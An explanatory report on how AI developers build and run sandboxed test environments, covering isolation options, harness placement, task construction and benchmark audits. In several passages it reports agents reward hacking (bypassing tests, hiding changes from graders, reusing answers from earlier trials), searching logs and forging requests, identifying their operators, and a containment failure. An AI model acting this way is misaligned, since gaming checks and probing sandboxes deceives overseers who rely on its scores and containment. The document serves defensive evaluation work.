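# How AI developers build and run the test environments that check their models

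## What evaluation infrastructure is and when developers use it

Evaluation infrastructure is the set of systems an AI developer uses to give a model tasks, record what it does and score the results. Developers use it throughout training and again before release. Its central part is the sandbox, an isolated computer environment where a model's commands run without reaching other systems. Supporting software starts the sandbox, connects the model to it, checks the model's work and cleans up afterwards.

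### Why testing an agent takes a running computer

According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers, evaluators used to test a chatbot by asking it a question and judging its text reply, for example with an answer key or a human reader. Models now use tools, keep track of information over many steps and act within a larger workflow. A model working this way is called an agent.

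An agent changes the state of a computer, for example by editing a file, starting a web server or adding a row to a database. Its closing message is only a claim about that change. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. Success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database, and a grader that read only the message would pass an agent that claimed a booking without making one. So the tester has to supply a database, keep it running during the attempt and check it for the reservation at the end.

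The agent also needs the computer during the attempt. An agent fixing a bug runs the program, reads the error and uses it to choose the next command, so nobody can script the exchange in advance. Because a model wrote those commands, they may also do damage. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent software, sandboxes limit what the agent can read, write and modify, and make runs reproducible enough for an engineer to diagnose a failure. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical sandbox for code as a Linux system inside a Docker container. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel.

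### One coding task from start to finish

In *Sandman*, Amazon engineers Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the whole sequence for coding tasks. The paper is named after the service that creates the sandboxes Amazon uses to train agents.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in an open-source library, where a function returns the wrong date in leap years. The task's author supplies a written description of the bug, the library's code from before the fix, and a disk image, which is a saved copy of a file system with the right version of every program the library depends on. These make up the task environment, which is everything the task needs inside the sandbox. The author also supplies tests that a correct fix should pass.

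The training program requests a sandbox built from that image, with a set amount of processing power and memory. Sandman starts one and provides it only after it passes a health check. The harness, which is the software around the model, then gives the model instructions and tools, passes its commands to the sandbox and returns the output. The model might first search for the function's name. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then opens a file, changes a line, runs the program, and so on over many turns. A shell process stays open throughout, so a server that the model started five commands ago is still running. In traces that Yan and colleagues sampled from two groups of training runs, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetimes idle, waiting for the model's next action.

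When the model stops, the training program extracts a patch, which lists the lines that changed, and applies it in a second sandbox made from the same image. There, a grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. For the leap-year bug, the grader is a program consisting of the official tests, which the system restores before running them. The training program also removes test-configuration files from the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

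That agent's trick was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Anthropic has encountered it too. On its Transparency Hub, where it publishes summaries of its model tests, the company reports that in some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated grader to pass.

Some systems grade the sandbox as the agent left it. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for running several agent benchmarks under one harness, keeps the environment's final state for the grader. This suits tasks whose result is a running service or a filled database, which a patch would not capture. The drawback is that the agent was free to alter the machine the grader inspects.

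A rollout, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the final state. Each rollout leaves a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and outputs, including the model's reasoning where available. For the leap-year bug, a transcript could show whether the model traced the fault or found the published fix and copied it, even though the patch might look identical in both cases.

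The program saves the score and the transcript, then deletes both sandboxes because data left over from one attempt can distort the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from previous trials.

### Four uses of the same machinery

Developers run this sequence to train a model, to check saved versions of it during training, to test it before release, and to test models that only their own staff use.

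In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm updates it towards behaviour that scored well. The leap-year rollout could be one of many thousands in such a run, and its score would go to the algorithm as a reward. During the run, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. A team might test Monday's and Friday's checkpoints on the same 500 bugs to see whether the training in between helped.

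*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs for its own models. DSec serves both RL training and evaluation, and a single unit handles about three million sandboxes a day.

On DSec, a checkpoint test runs much like a training rollout, with the same kind of sandbox, the same kind of commands, and a check at the end. The difference, according to Huang and colleagues, is that evaluation rollouts measure the model, while training rollouts update it. If a faulty grader passes bad work in an evaluation, people read a wrong score, which they can still correct from the transcripts. In training, the algorithm acts on the score whether or not anyone looks at it, and if the fault recurs over thousands of rollouts, the model learns to produce the bad work.

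Evaluation and training are not always clearly separate. *nostalgebraist's shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, objects to a process in one system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model. The developer ran the same tests on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide the training towards passing. A model produced this way will mostly pass the tests because it was guided towards passing them, so a pass is no longer clear evidence of good alignment. Part of the argument rests on a guess, since the card does not say that the developer trained until enough tests passed. But the objection is persuasive even without the guess, because people who choose the next training step by looking at test scores are feeding those scores back into the model, only more slowly than an algorithm would.

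Before release, developers run capability tests, which measure what a model can do when it tries, such as breaking into a practice network, and behaviour tests, which measure what it does when it has several options. To test the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic set programming tasks whose answers were already accessible from the computer, for example in a newer version of the software, and counted how often the model used those answers without telling the user. It did so less often than Claude Sonnet 5. Some testing starts long before the final model exists. OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training over several months, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

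Testing practice is least settled for models that developers use only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally". There is good reason to include internal models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff began limited use of a model built for very long tasks and saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. Tests usually come before use, but in this case the company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

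### What has to work before a score means anything

A benchmark score depends on the test environment as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991… and that some instructions were ambiguous. Some tasks also involved chance, so no agent could reproduce them exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the repairs and how much from the new harness.

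A score is meaningful only if the instructions are clear, the disk image is complete, the sandbox works properly, the grader is right, and the harness relays commands and results accurately. An early version of Sandman could report a failed command as successful if a message from the sandbox arrived in two pieces. Yan and colleagues could not establish from their records how often this happened. Agents also often install software from a package mirror, a service outside the sandbox that holds an internal copy of the public software repositories. Huang and colleagues warn that an outage there can make agents fail tasks and so corrupt rewards or evaluation results. A rollout that fails because of the test system is an infrastructure error. If the system does not recognise it as one, it counts the rollout as a failure by the model.

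Reliability comes down to five properties: correct tasks, repeatable conditions, honest grading, containment and resemblance to real use.

A task is correct if a competent agent can solve it from the instructions and an agent that does nothing fails it. According to Anthropic, an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found a task that asked the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked for it in one specific location. Before training starts, Amazon's system checks that each task's reference patch, the known correct fix, passes and that an empty patch fails. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, this check found two tasks that an empty patch passed.

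Conditions are repeatable if the same work gets the same verdict each time. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference patches from SWE-bench Verified under different execution conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 of them (3%). No model was involved, so the differences came only from the tests and the machines.

Honest grading means that a high score comes from doing the work and that good work gets a high score. Reward hacking earns a high score without doing the work, and the CORE-Bench grader scored good work too low. Containment means that whatever the model does during a test stays inside the test environment. Containment failed in July 2026, when activity from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

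No developer claims that its tests fully resemble real use. Anthropic advises testing an agent that works in roughly the same way as the one customers get, and OpenAI concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may also change how it behaves.

A developer cannot maximise all five at once. Cutting a sandbox off from the internet helps with containment, but it can make verdicts less consistent. In Amazon's trial, verdicts varied for 15 patches, and 11 of those varied when the system blocked outgoing traffic. Cutting off access also makes the sandbox less realistic, because working programmers often look things up online.

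### Who has published what

Amazon and DeepSeek have published the most about how their platforms work, including what went wrong. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released AgentENV, the sandbox system behind its Kimi K3 model, as open source in July 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Reports on individual models give shorter descriptions. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) outlines KwaiEnv, a platform that creates sandboxes, assigns tasks to them, monitors them and reclaims them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) stresses that code sandboxes must stay stable and reproducible under heavy parallel use.

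OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about test design and particular failures than about the platforms that run the tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces stronger isolation for the environments in which the company trains and evaluates models, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. It does not describe the system design or report the number of sandboxes or failed rollouts. A risk report from Anthropic covers sandboxing in training and evaluations in less than a page.

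The detailed engineering numbers come mostly from companies describing their own systems, and more from RL training than from safety tests before a release. Amazon's measurements, for example, come from training a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on software bugs. They are good evidence about how sandboxes fail under load, but it is much harder to judge from outside how often the same faults affect a frontier developer's tests for dangerous capabilities.

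## Choosing how strongly to isolate the model's code

A sandbox runs on a physical machine, called the host, which often carries hundreds or thousands of other sandboxes. How well the sandbox protects the host depends mainly on which kernel the model's code can reach. The kernel is the core of an operating system. To open a file, send data or start another program, a program has to send the kernel a request, called a system call. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it, according to *Isolation Levels*, a page in METR's documentation for Hawk. METR is a research organisation that tests frontier models, and it runs those tests on Hawk.

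### What separates the model's code from the host

The lightest option is a pool of environments that the developer starts in advance and reuses. FnCall, in DeepSeek's sandbox platform DSec, is one such pool. The platform runs each program and its files in a container that is already up, returns the output and then clears away what the program left behind. Huang and colleagues call this cleanup "best-effort", and nothing else separates successive tasks in the same container. The pool suits short jobs that do not depend on earlier ones, such as checking a puzzle solution, compiling code or timing a program on a graphics processor (GPU). Tasks that need a web server to keep running between the model's actions require a different option.

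A fresh container for each task avoids leftovers from earlier tasks. Each container has its own view of files, processes and network, but its system calls go to a kernel it shares with the other containers. Containers can run most of the Linux software that repository tasks need. However, a kernel fault affects every container on that kernel, and an agent can trigger one by accident. On DSec, an agent searching every file on its system for a piece of text read a special file provided by the kernel, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. A capable model may also gain administrator rights inside its container. *Sandboxing*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, therefore advises testers not to rely on a restricted user account to contain the model.

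gVisor is a program that takes the kernel's place. When the model's code makes a system call, gVisor's main component, the Sentry, does the work itself and does not pass the call to the host, according to gVisor's documentation. The Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some operations, but gVisor's *Security Model* describes how the design restricts it to a smaller and safer set of calls. An attack written for the Linux kernel therefore meets a different program, one written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. gVisor can use the processor's virtualisation features but does not require them.

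The drawback is that some programs may fail, because the Sentry has to reimplement every Linux feature they use. gVisor (2026) reports large gains in compatibility over recent years and demonstrates three agents, their local models and a chat server running in gVisor sandboxes. The demonstration shows that much software works, but it gives no failure rate across ordinary repositories. gVisor also imitates some interfaces that an ordinary container locks, so people testing whether an agent can break out may think the sandbox is open when it is not. METR advises scoring such a test by whether the agent reached the host.

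A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so model-written code that takes over that kernel controls only one sandbox. To reach the host, the code would also have to exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. DSec uses Firecracker to start and manage its microVMs. MicroVMs can run Linux programs, including Docker, so a task can start its own containers.

A full virtual machine imitates a whole computer and can run a complete commercial operating system. DSec runs Android this way using QEMU, an older and more general program than Firecracker. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service that gives every session its own virtual machine, offers Windows, Linux and Android, and destroys the machine when the session ends. Developers usually choose a full virtual machine over a microVM for the software it can run. Huang and colleagues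 rate the isolation of the two as equally strong.

They compare start-up and memory without giving seconds or megabytes, so the table is relative. Its entries for gVisor follow from the design.

| Option | Start-up | Memory | What a failed boundary exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable pool | None, since the environment is already running | Lowest, since a few environments serve many tasks | Other tasks that use the same container, then the kernel beneath it |
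| Container | Fast | Low | The shared kernel and every container on it |
| Container behind gVisor | One extra program to start, but no machine to boot | The extra program's own memory | The host's kernel, if the attack also gets past the restricted calls |
| MicroVM | Slower than a container | Higher, since each sandbox has its own kernel and file cache | The host and the other sandboxes on it |
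| Full virtual machine | Usually slowest | Highest | The host and the other sandboxes on it |

### What stronger isolation costs

DSec offers four backends through one programming interface: FnCall, containers, Firecracker microVMs and full virtual machines. Whoever submits a task chooses the backend. FnCall runs short jobs, and containers run software engineering and general tool-use tasks. MicroVMs are for security tasks and computer use, in which the model operates a browser or desktop. Full virtual machines run Android and graphics-heavy work. Containers and microVMs account for most of the sandboxes and most of the resource use.

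DeepSeek runs its containers, and the FnCall pool, inside QEMU virtual machines rather than directly on the host. If an agent crashes or takes over the kernel under its container, it is still inside a virtual machine, and the physical host keeps running. The other containers in that virtual machine are not protected, because they share the kernel. This arrangement uses fewer resources than giving every sandbox its own virtual machine, and is a sensible compromise where the main danger is an accident. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the access controls they added inside the sandbox offer no general defence against an agent that triggers kernel bugs.

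Fewer sandboxes fit on one machine when each has its own kernel. DSec has run stably with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a node, which is one machine in the cluster. Huang and colleagues report these as observed loads, not limits. A group of nearly 160 nodes has about 250 TB of memory, or roughly 1.6 TB per node. At these densities, each container would have about half a gigabyte and each microVM about two gigabytes. The largest jobs on DSec request up to 32,000 sandboxes, which would need 10 nodes as containers or 40 as microVMs at the same densities.

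The fourfold difference does not measure the overhead of isolation alone, because the microVMs serve security and computer-use tasks, which may need more memory under any form of isolation. On one production node that DeepSeek tracked for a day, containers peaked at 1,048 and microVMs at 524, a twofold difference. The container figures also include the outer virtual machines.

Some of the extra memory is wasted, and a developer can recover it. When a microVM reads a file from its virtual disk, the host and the microVM may each keep a copy in memory. A microVM also keeps memory that its programs have released, unless it reports the free space to the host. Both kinds of waste last as long as the sandbox does, and the median microVM on DSec runs for 15.5 minutes. DeepSeek tested a remedy for each problem on a real training workload. Letting microVMs share the host's copy of a file cut peak memory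 by 40.2%, though peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Finding unused file data inside the microVM and returning that memory to the host cut total memory use over the run by 21.2%, but barely changed the peak.

Stronger isolation can also make a correct task fail. In METR's microVMs, 32-bit programs do not run by default. On one of its two microVM types, a browser that builds its own internal sandbox also fails, and METR directs testers to run tasks that need such a browser under gVisor. None of METR's stronger boundaries gives the sandbox a GPU, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. METR suggests compensating for the weaker isolation by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or using a dedicated machine.

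Monitoring that comes with the isolation can slow a task down. METR's other microVM type, built on software called Kata Containers, can record each program before letting it start. In METR's measurement on half a processor, a loop that ran programs one after another started about 35 a second with this recording and about 410 without it. The recording caused the slowdown, not the virtual machine, and the difference disappeared when 64 loops ran at once. An agent that compiles a large project one file at a time could still exceed its time limit because of the recording rather than a lack of ability.

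The Kata system also shuts down a virtual machine that moves more than about 8 GiB of data in total. METR reports the loss of a virtual machine under a specific error name, so testers can count it as an infrastructure error instead of a model failure.

### Where the harness should run

The harness has to reach both the model and the sandbox. It can run outside the sandbox and send commands in, or run inside, alongside the code the model writes.

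The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends the model's commands in. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for this design, since the commands come from a program that the agent does not control. Another reason is that testers can change the sandbox without rebuilding the rest of the test.

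In METR's Hawk, which uses Inspect, the harness is a trusted program that runs outside the sandbox. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the harness makes every call to the model, so an agent that takes over its sandbox finds neither a key for the model nor the address of the service that provides it. The harness sends commands through the cluster's management system, so the tester can also cut the sandbox off from every network. The harness can use the same system to reach a container with hidden tests beside the agent's container, while the agent can't reach those tests over the network.

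This protection depends on how people write the tools. In Inspect, a tool is Python code that runs in the evaluation process, except for any work it explicitly sends to the sandbox. If a tester writes a tool that downloads a web page but forgets to send the download to the sandbox, the download will run on the tester's own machine, even if the sandbox has no network access. AISI also foresees agents trying to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox and is considering defences.

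One reason to put the harness inside the sandbox is to test the same product that customers use. Many coding agents are finished programs built to run on the machine whose files they edit, and a tester who moves the harness elsewhere may have to change it. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that places each coding agent in its own microVM, so the boundary surrounds the harness as well as the commands. With its V4.1 model, DeepSeek began running the harness and its tools in one sandbox, mainly so that rollouts would survive interruptions to training. A separate container manages that sandbox and works with any harness.

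The main drawback of running other software on the same machine as the model's code is that the code can interfere with it. Agents on DSec searched the logs of a platform component inside the sandbox for leaked answers and tried to forge requests to that component. A harness inside the sandbox would be open to similar tampering, so its record of the run would be weaker evidence than one kept outside.

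A harness inside the sandbox also needs a connection to the model, and usually a credential. Docker's design keeps credentials behind a proxy, a program that makes requests on the agent's behalf. According to a University of Cambridge guide, when a user signs in to Claude from such a sandbox, the session token stays on the host. The remaining connections can still reveal who runs the sandbox. AISI tested an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only outside access was through internal proxies to language models. The agent identified AISI from domain names in network settings and security certificates, and also worked out the operator's full name.

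The harness belongs outside the sandbox when a test measures the worst that a model could do, because the agent then cannot rewrite it and the sandbox needs no connection to the model. When the test is of a finished product, the harness belongs inside the sandbox, with the credentials, the grader and a second copy of the transcript kept elsewhere. Inspect has a "local" setting that runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation. AISI's *Sandboxes* reserves this setting for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox. METR blocks it altogether, because on Hawk the model's commands would run with access to the harness's credentials.

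### Treating tools, host and network separately

AISI's toolkit includes a protocol for rating isolation on three scales. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host covers how well the sandbox stops the model from escaping to the host machine or damaging it. Network covers which outside systems the model can reach. The toolkit supplies three plugins for building the sandbox: Docker Compose for simple groups of containers, Kubernetes for larger environments that grow and shrink with demand, and Proxmox for virtual machines in high-risk tests.

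Separating the scales matters because strong isolation on one does not make up for weak isolation on another. For example, a model may run in a microVM with no network connection, but if the tester turns on the web search that some model providers offer, the search runs on the provider's servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR tells its users to treat such a tool as network access. Docker's product has a similar gap on the host side, because some tool servers run on the user's own machine, outside the microVM. Docker warns users to treat them as trusted.

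A shared folder can also weaken the boundary between a container and its host. If an agent's container can write to a folder on the host, the agent could change the configuration of later tests and give them more access than the tester intended. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders unless the tester explicitly allows them.

AISI says it is currently most concerned about accidental damage to infrastructure, though it increasingly runs tests in which the agent is supposed to try to escape. Those tests may need a different setting on all three scales, even for the same model.

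### Choosing for three tasks

A developer can make the choice in this order:

1. List the software that the task needs, and rule out any option that cannot run it.
2. Assume that the boundary fails, and list what the model's code would then reach.
3. Take the cheapest remaining option whose failure would be acceptable.
4. Set the tools and the network separately, and keep the harness outside unless the harness is part of what the test measures.
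5. Run a known correct solution in the finished sandbox, then a small batch of rollouts, before starting thousands.

A short programming puzzle, such as writing a function that finds the longest palindrome in a string, needs one language, no extra packages and nothing that lasts beyond a single run, so a reusable pool is enough. If the cleanup between runs fails, a later attempt might find an earlier solution. The tester can limit the harm by keeping the expected answers out of the pool and comparing outputs elsewhere. The model needs only a tool for submitting code, and the pool needs no network access. If the model is supposed to debug its program over several turns, the task should move to a fresh container.

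The leap-year bug task requires exact library versions and a shell that stays open for many turns, both of which a container provides. Since an agent can accidentally crash a kernel and end other rollouts that share it, the container should run inside a virtual machine, as on DSec, or behind gVisor. The harness runs outside the sandbox if the developer wants to know what the model can do, and inside it if the developer is testing a particular coding product. The developer can limit network access to the package mirror. If the library's own tests start Docker containers, a microVM is the better choice.

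In a cybersecurity test, the agent might write attack code to break into a practice server, and that code may run in the wrong place. In one task on DSec, attack commands meant for a separate target machine ran inside the agent's own container and crashed its kernel. The agent and the target should therefore each have their own microVM, though a target that runs Windows needs a full virtual machine. Both should run on machines that carry no unrelated work. The harness and all credentials should stay outside these virtual machines, the provider's web search should be off, and the network should reach only the target. Isolation doesn't limit what the agent does within the systems it can reach, so for high-risk runs METR recommends that a person review the agent's tool calls as they happen and be able to stop the run.

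## Building tasks and checking that they can be solved

A fault in the task environment can make a capable model fail or an incapable one pass, however strong the isolation is.

### Assembling an environment from layers

DeepSeek's platform DSec builds each environment from three parts. The base image holds the operating system and general software, such as Ubuntu with Python 3.10. The workspace holds the task's code repository and the packages only this task needs. Toolkits hold the programs the agent works with, including DeepSeek's own harness, and engineers update them often. For the leap-year bug, the base image might be Linux with an old version of Python, the workspace would be the date library as it was before the fix, and the toolkits might be a file editor and a search tool.

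The simplest way to package these parts is to put all three into one disk image. With thousands of tasks, however, upgrades take a lot of work, because engineers have to rebuild every image that contains the part they changed. Huang and colleagues estimate that upgrading m base images used with N workspaces takes on the order of m × N rebuilds, and that upgrading k toolkits takes on the order of k × N. If the parts stay separate, engineers rebuild only what changed, so the numbers fall to m and k.

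In one week in early 2026, DSec's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces. Its microVMs used 53,590 workspaces but only two base images. When base images and workspaces are stored as separate layers, a security fix to a base image requires rebuilding only that image. If each microVM workspace were instead combined with its base image, and the workspaces were split evenly between the two bases, the fix would require rebuilding about 26,800 images.

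When a sandbox starts, a Linux feature called overlayfs stacks the layers and presents them as a single set of folders. The base image is at the bottom, the workspace above it and the toolkits on top. If two layers contain a file with the same name and location, the agent sees the one from the higher layer. These layers are read-only, and whatever the agent writes goes into a separate writable layer, so one rollout cannot change the files that the next one starts from.

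Huang and colleagues also considered two simpler methods. One attaches a read-only folder from the host to the sandbox, but the folder hides whatever was already at that location, and some programs fail because they need to write to their own installation folder. The other ships the workspace and tools as a compressed archive, which every sandbox has to unpack. DeepSeek compared archives with layers by replaying the same recorded tool calls under both methods, so that only the packaging differed. The replay took 79 minutes with archives and 45 with layers, and the archives caused about 5.5 times as much writing to disk.

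A new toolkit in a shared layer reaches thousands of tasks at once, and one of its files can hide a file that a task depends on. After updating a shared layer, developers should therefore rerun the known correct solutions for the tasks that use it.

### Agents that build environments for other agents

Preparing a workspace involves finding the right package versions, getting the project to compile and making its tests run. Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to do this by hand for as many environments as RL on agents requires, so DeepSeek has agents do it.

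A builder agent works in an ordinary DSec sandbox, installing packages and fixing errors until the software runs. At any point it can call the function pack_diff, which saves the changes on the disk as a snapshot. The platform can later restore the snapshot as a new sandbox. The snapshot serves as the environment, so nobody has to write separate build instructions that might not reproduce it. The builder's instructions limit how much load the finished environment may put on shared machines. An internal platform then checks the quality of each environment and exports it in a standard format for training or evaluation.

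A builder may need the answer to check its own work. For example, it might apply the official fix to show that the leap-year tests work. The corrected file, a compiled copy or a test log could then stay on the disk, where the agent that attempts the task could find it. DeepSeek gives builders separate accounts from the agents that attempt the tasks, and it removes leftover build data from the writable layer before saving the snapshot. These precautions are necessary because agents on DSec search their machines for leftover answers. A developer can test the cleanup by searching the finished environment for distinctive lines from the reference solution.

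Huang and colleagues' experiments measure speed, memory and processor use, not how many agent-built tasks are faulty. One likely fault is that an agent misreads a bug report, then writes tests for the wrong behaviour and a solution that passes them. The agent's own checks will not reveal this, so a different model or a person has to compare the tests with the original report.

### Five checks before a task goes into use

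The easiest check is to confirm that the reference solution passes. The developer starts a fresh sandbox with the account, time limit and network rules that the agent will have, applies the reference solution and runs the grader. If it fails, the fault lies in the environment, the grader or the solution, because no model took part. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task for this reason. Developers need to repeat the check because tasks can become outdated. According to the change notes in the repository for *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of long coding tasks, Scale AI removed some outdated tests, including tests that required the year to be 2025. A reference solution that had passed such a test could start failing when the year changed.

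Next, an empty solution has to fail the tests, as Amazon's system requires. This check catches only tests that any submission would pass, so trying a half-finished solution is a stronger check. In the leap-year task, for example, the tests cover too little if they accept a patch that gives the right date in 2024 but wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year.

The tests must also accept correct solutions that differ from the reference, which is harder to check automatically. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task asks for diagrams that show the types declared in the code. The official fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by that name, which is not in the task description. A working solution with a differently named function therefore fails before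 any test runs. The reference solution passes, so the first check does not reveal the fault. To find such faults, the developer needs solutions from people or models that have not seen the reference, and a reviewer to read the ones that the grader rejects.

The instructions also have to state everything the tests require. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three problems, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two. Instructions can also contradict the tests, even by a single character. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two.

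Unclear instructions can also change which model looks better. Anthropic describes several METR tasks in which agents were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts working independently would agree on whether an attempt passed.

Finally, the agent must be able to reach every file and service that the task needs. In May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on several Google Drive links, but its sandbox unintentionally made the task impossible because it had no internet access. People or agents who build a task may have access that the agent attempting it lacks, so a script should open each file and contact each service from inside the finished sandbox.

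Leaving out tasks that will not run changes what the score covers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on those 477 tasks could correspond to a score from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23.

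Some faults appear only when models attempt the task. According to Anthropic, if a frontier model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. After each large run, a developer can list the tasks that were never passed and check their instructions and graders first.

A set of tasks can be a poor test even if each task is sound. If every task rewards searching the web, developers may produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic therefore tested Claude's web search with both tasks that call for a search, such as finding the weather, and tasks that the model should answer from memory, such as naming the founder of Apple.

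### What audits of two coding benchmarks found

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task has tests that fail before the official fix and pass after it, and others that should pass both before and after, to check that nothing else broke. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

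That review missed many faults. For the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention, as in the sympy task. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

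OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. An audit that starts from failures would be especially likely to miss tests that accept bad work.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents examined each task several times with access to its repository, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and formed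 a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so this estimate could also be too low.

OpenAI ran both audits, and it sells coding models that people compare on these benchmarks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in an index run by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis. So OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting SWE-Bench Pro. But the first audit found fault with a benchmark OpenAI had created, and the second led OpenAI to withdraw its own advice less than five months after giving it.

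Outside evidence supports the general finding. Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, while Datacurve's page gives 25% and 8%. These are error rates over attempts, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's share of broken tasks. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the result, and its judge can make mistakes. Still, its random sample avoids the bias towards failures in OpenAI's audits, and it also found that the tests wrongly rejected solutions more often than they wrongly accepted them.

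METR (2026) looked for the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them, and METR concluded that many changes that pass the tests would not be merged. Maintainers also care about style and upkeep, so a change they reject may still fix the bug. The study shows that passing the tests is a lower standard than acceptance by a project, but it does not directly count faulty tests.

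Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit, which OpenAI published on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scale had been repairing the benchmark before then, removing outdated tests and fixing a group of tasks that took too long to grade.

According to OpenAI, many of the faults arise because the tasks reuse bug reports and tests that programmers wrote for colleagues who could ask questions, and because the tests check one particular change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. This costs more, but Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures can be enough to start with.

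### What a score of 80% implies

If 30 tasks in a set of 100 have tests that reject every correct answer, even a perfect agent that works honestly can score at most 70%. On SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, however, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so even a model that solved every sound task must also have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105. "Broken" therefore cannot mean "impossible to pass" in every case. OpenAI's four main categories of fault affect scores in different ways:

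| Fault | Usual effect on an honest score | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one particular solution | Lowers it | Try different correct solutions |
| Instructions leave out something the tests require | Lowers it | Compare the instructions with the tests |
| Instructions mislead or contradict the tests | Lowers it | Compare the instructions with the tests |
| Tests cover too little | Raises it | Try an empty and a half-finished solution |

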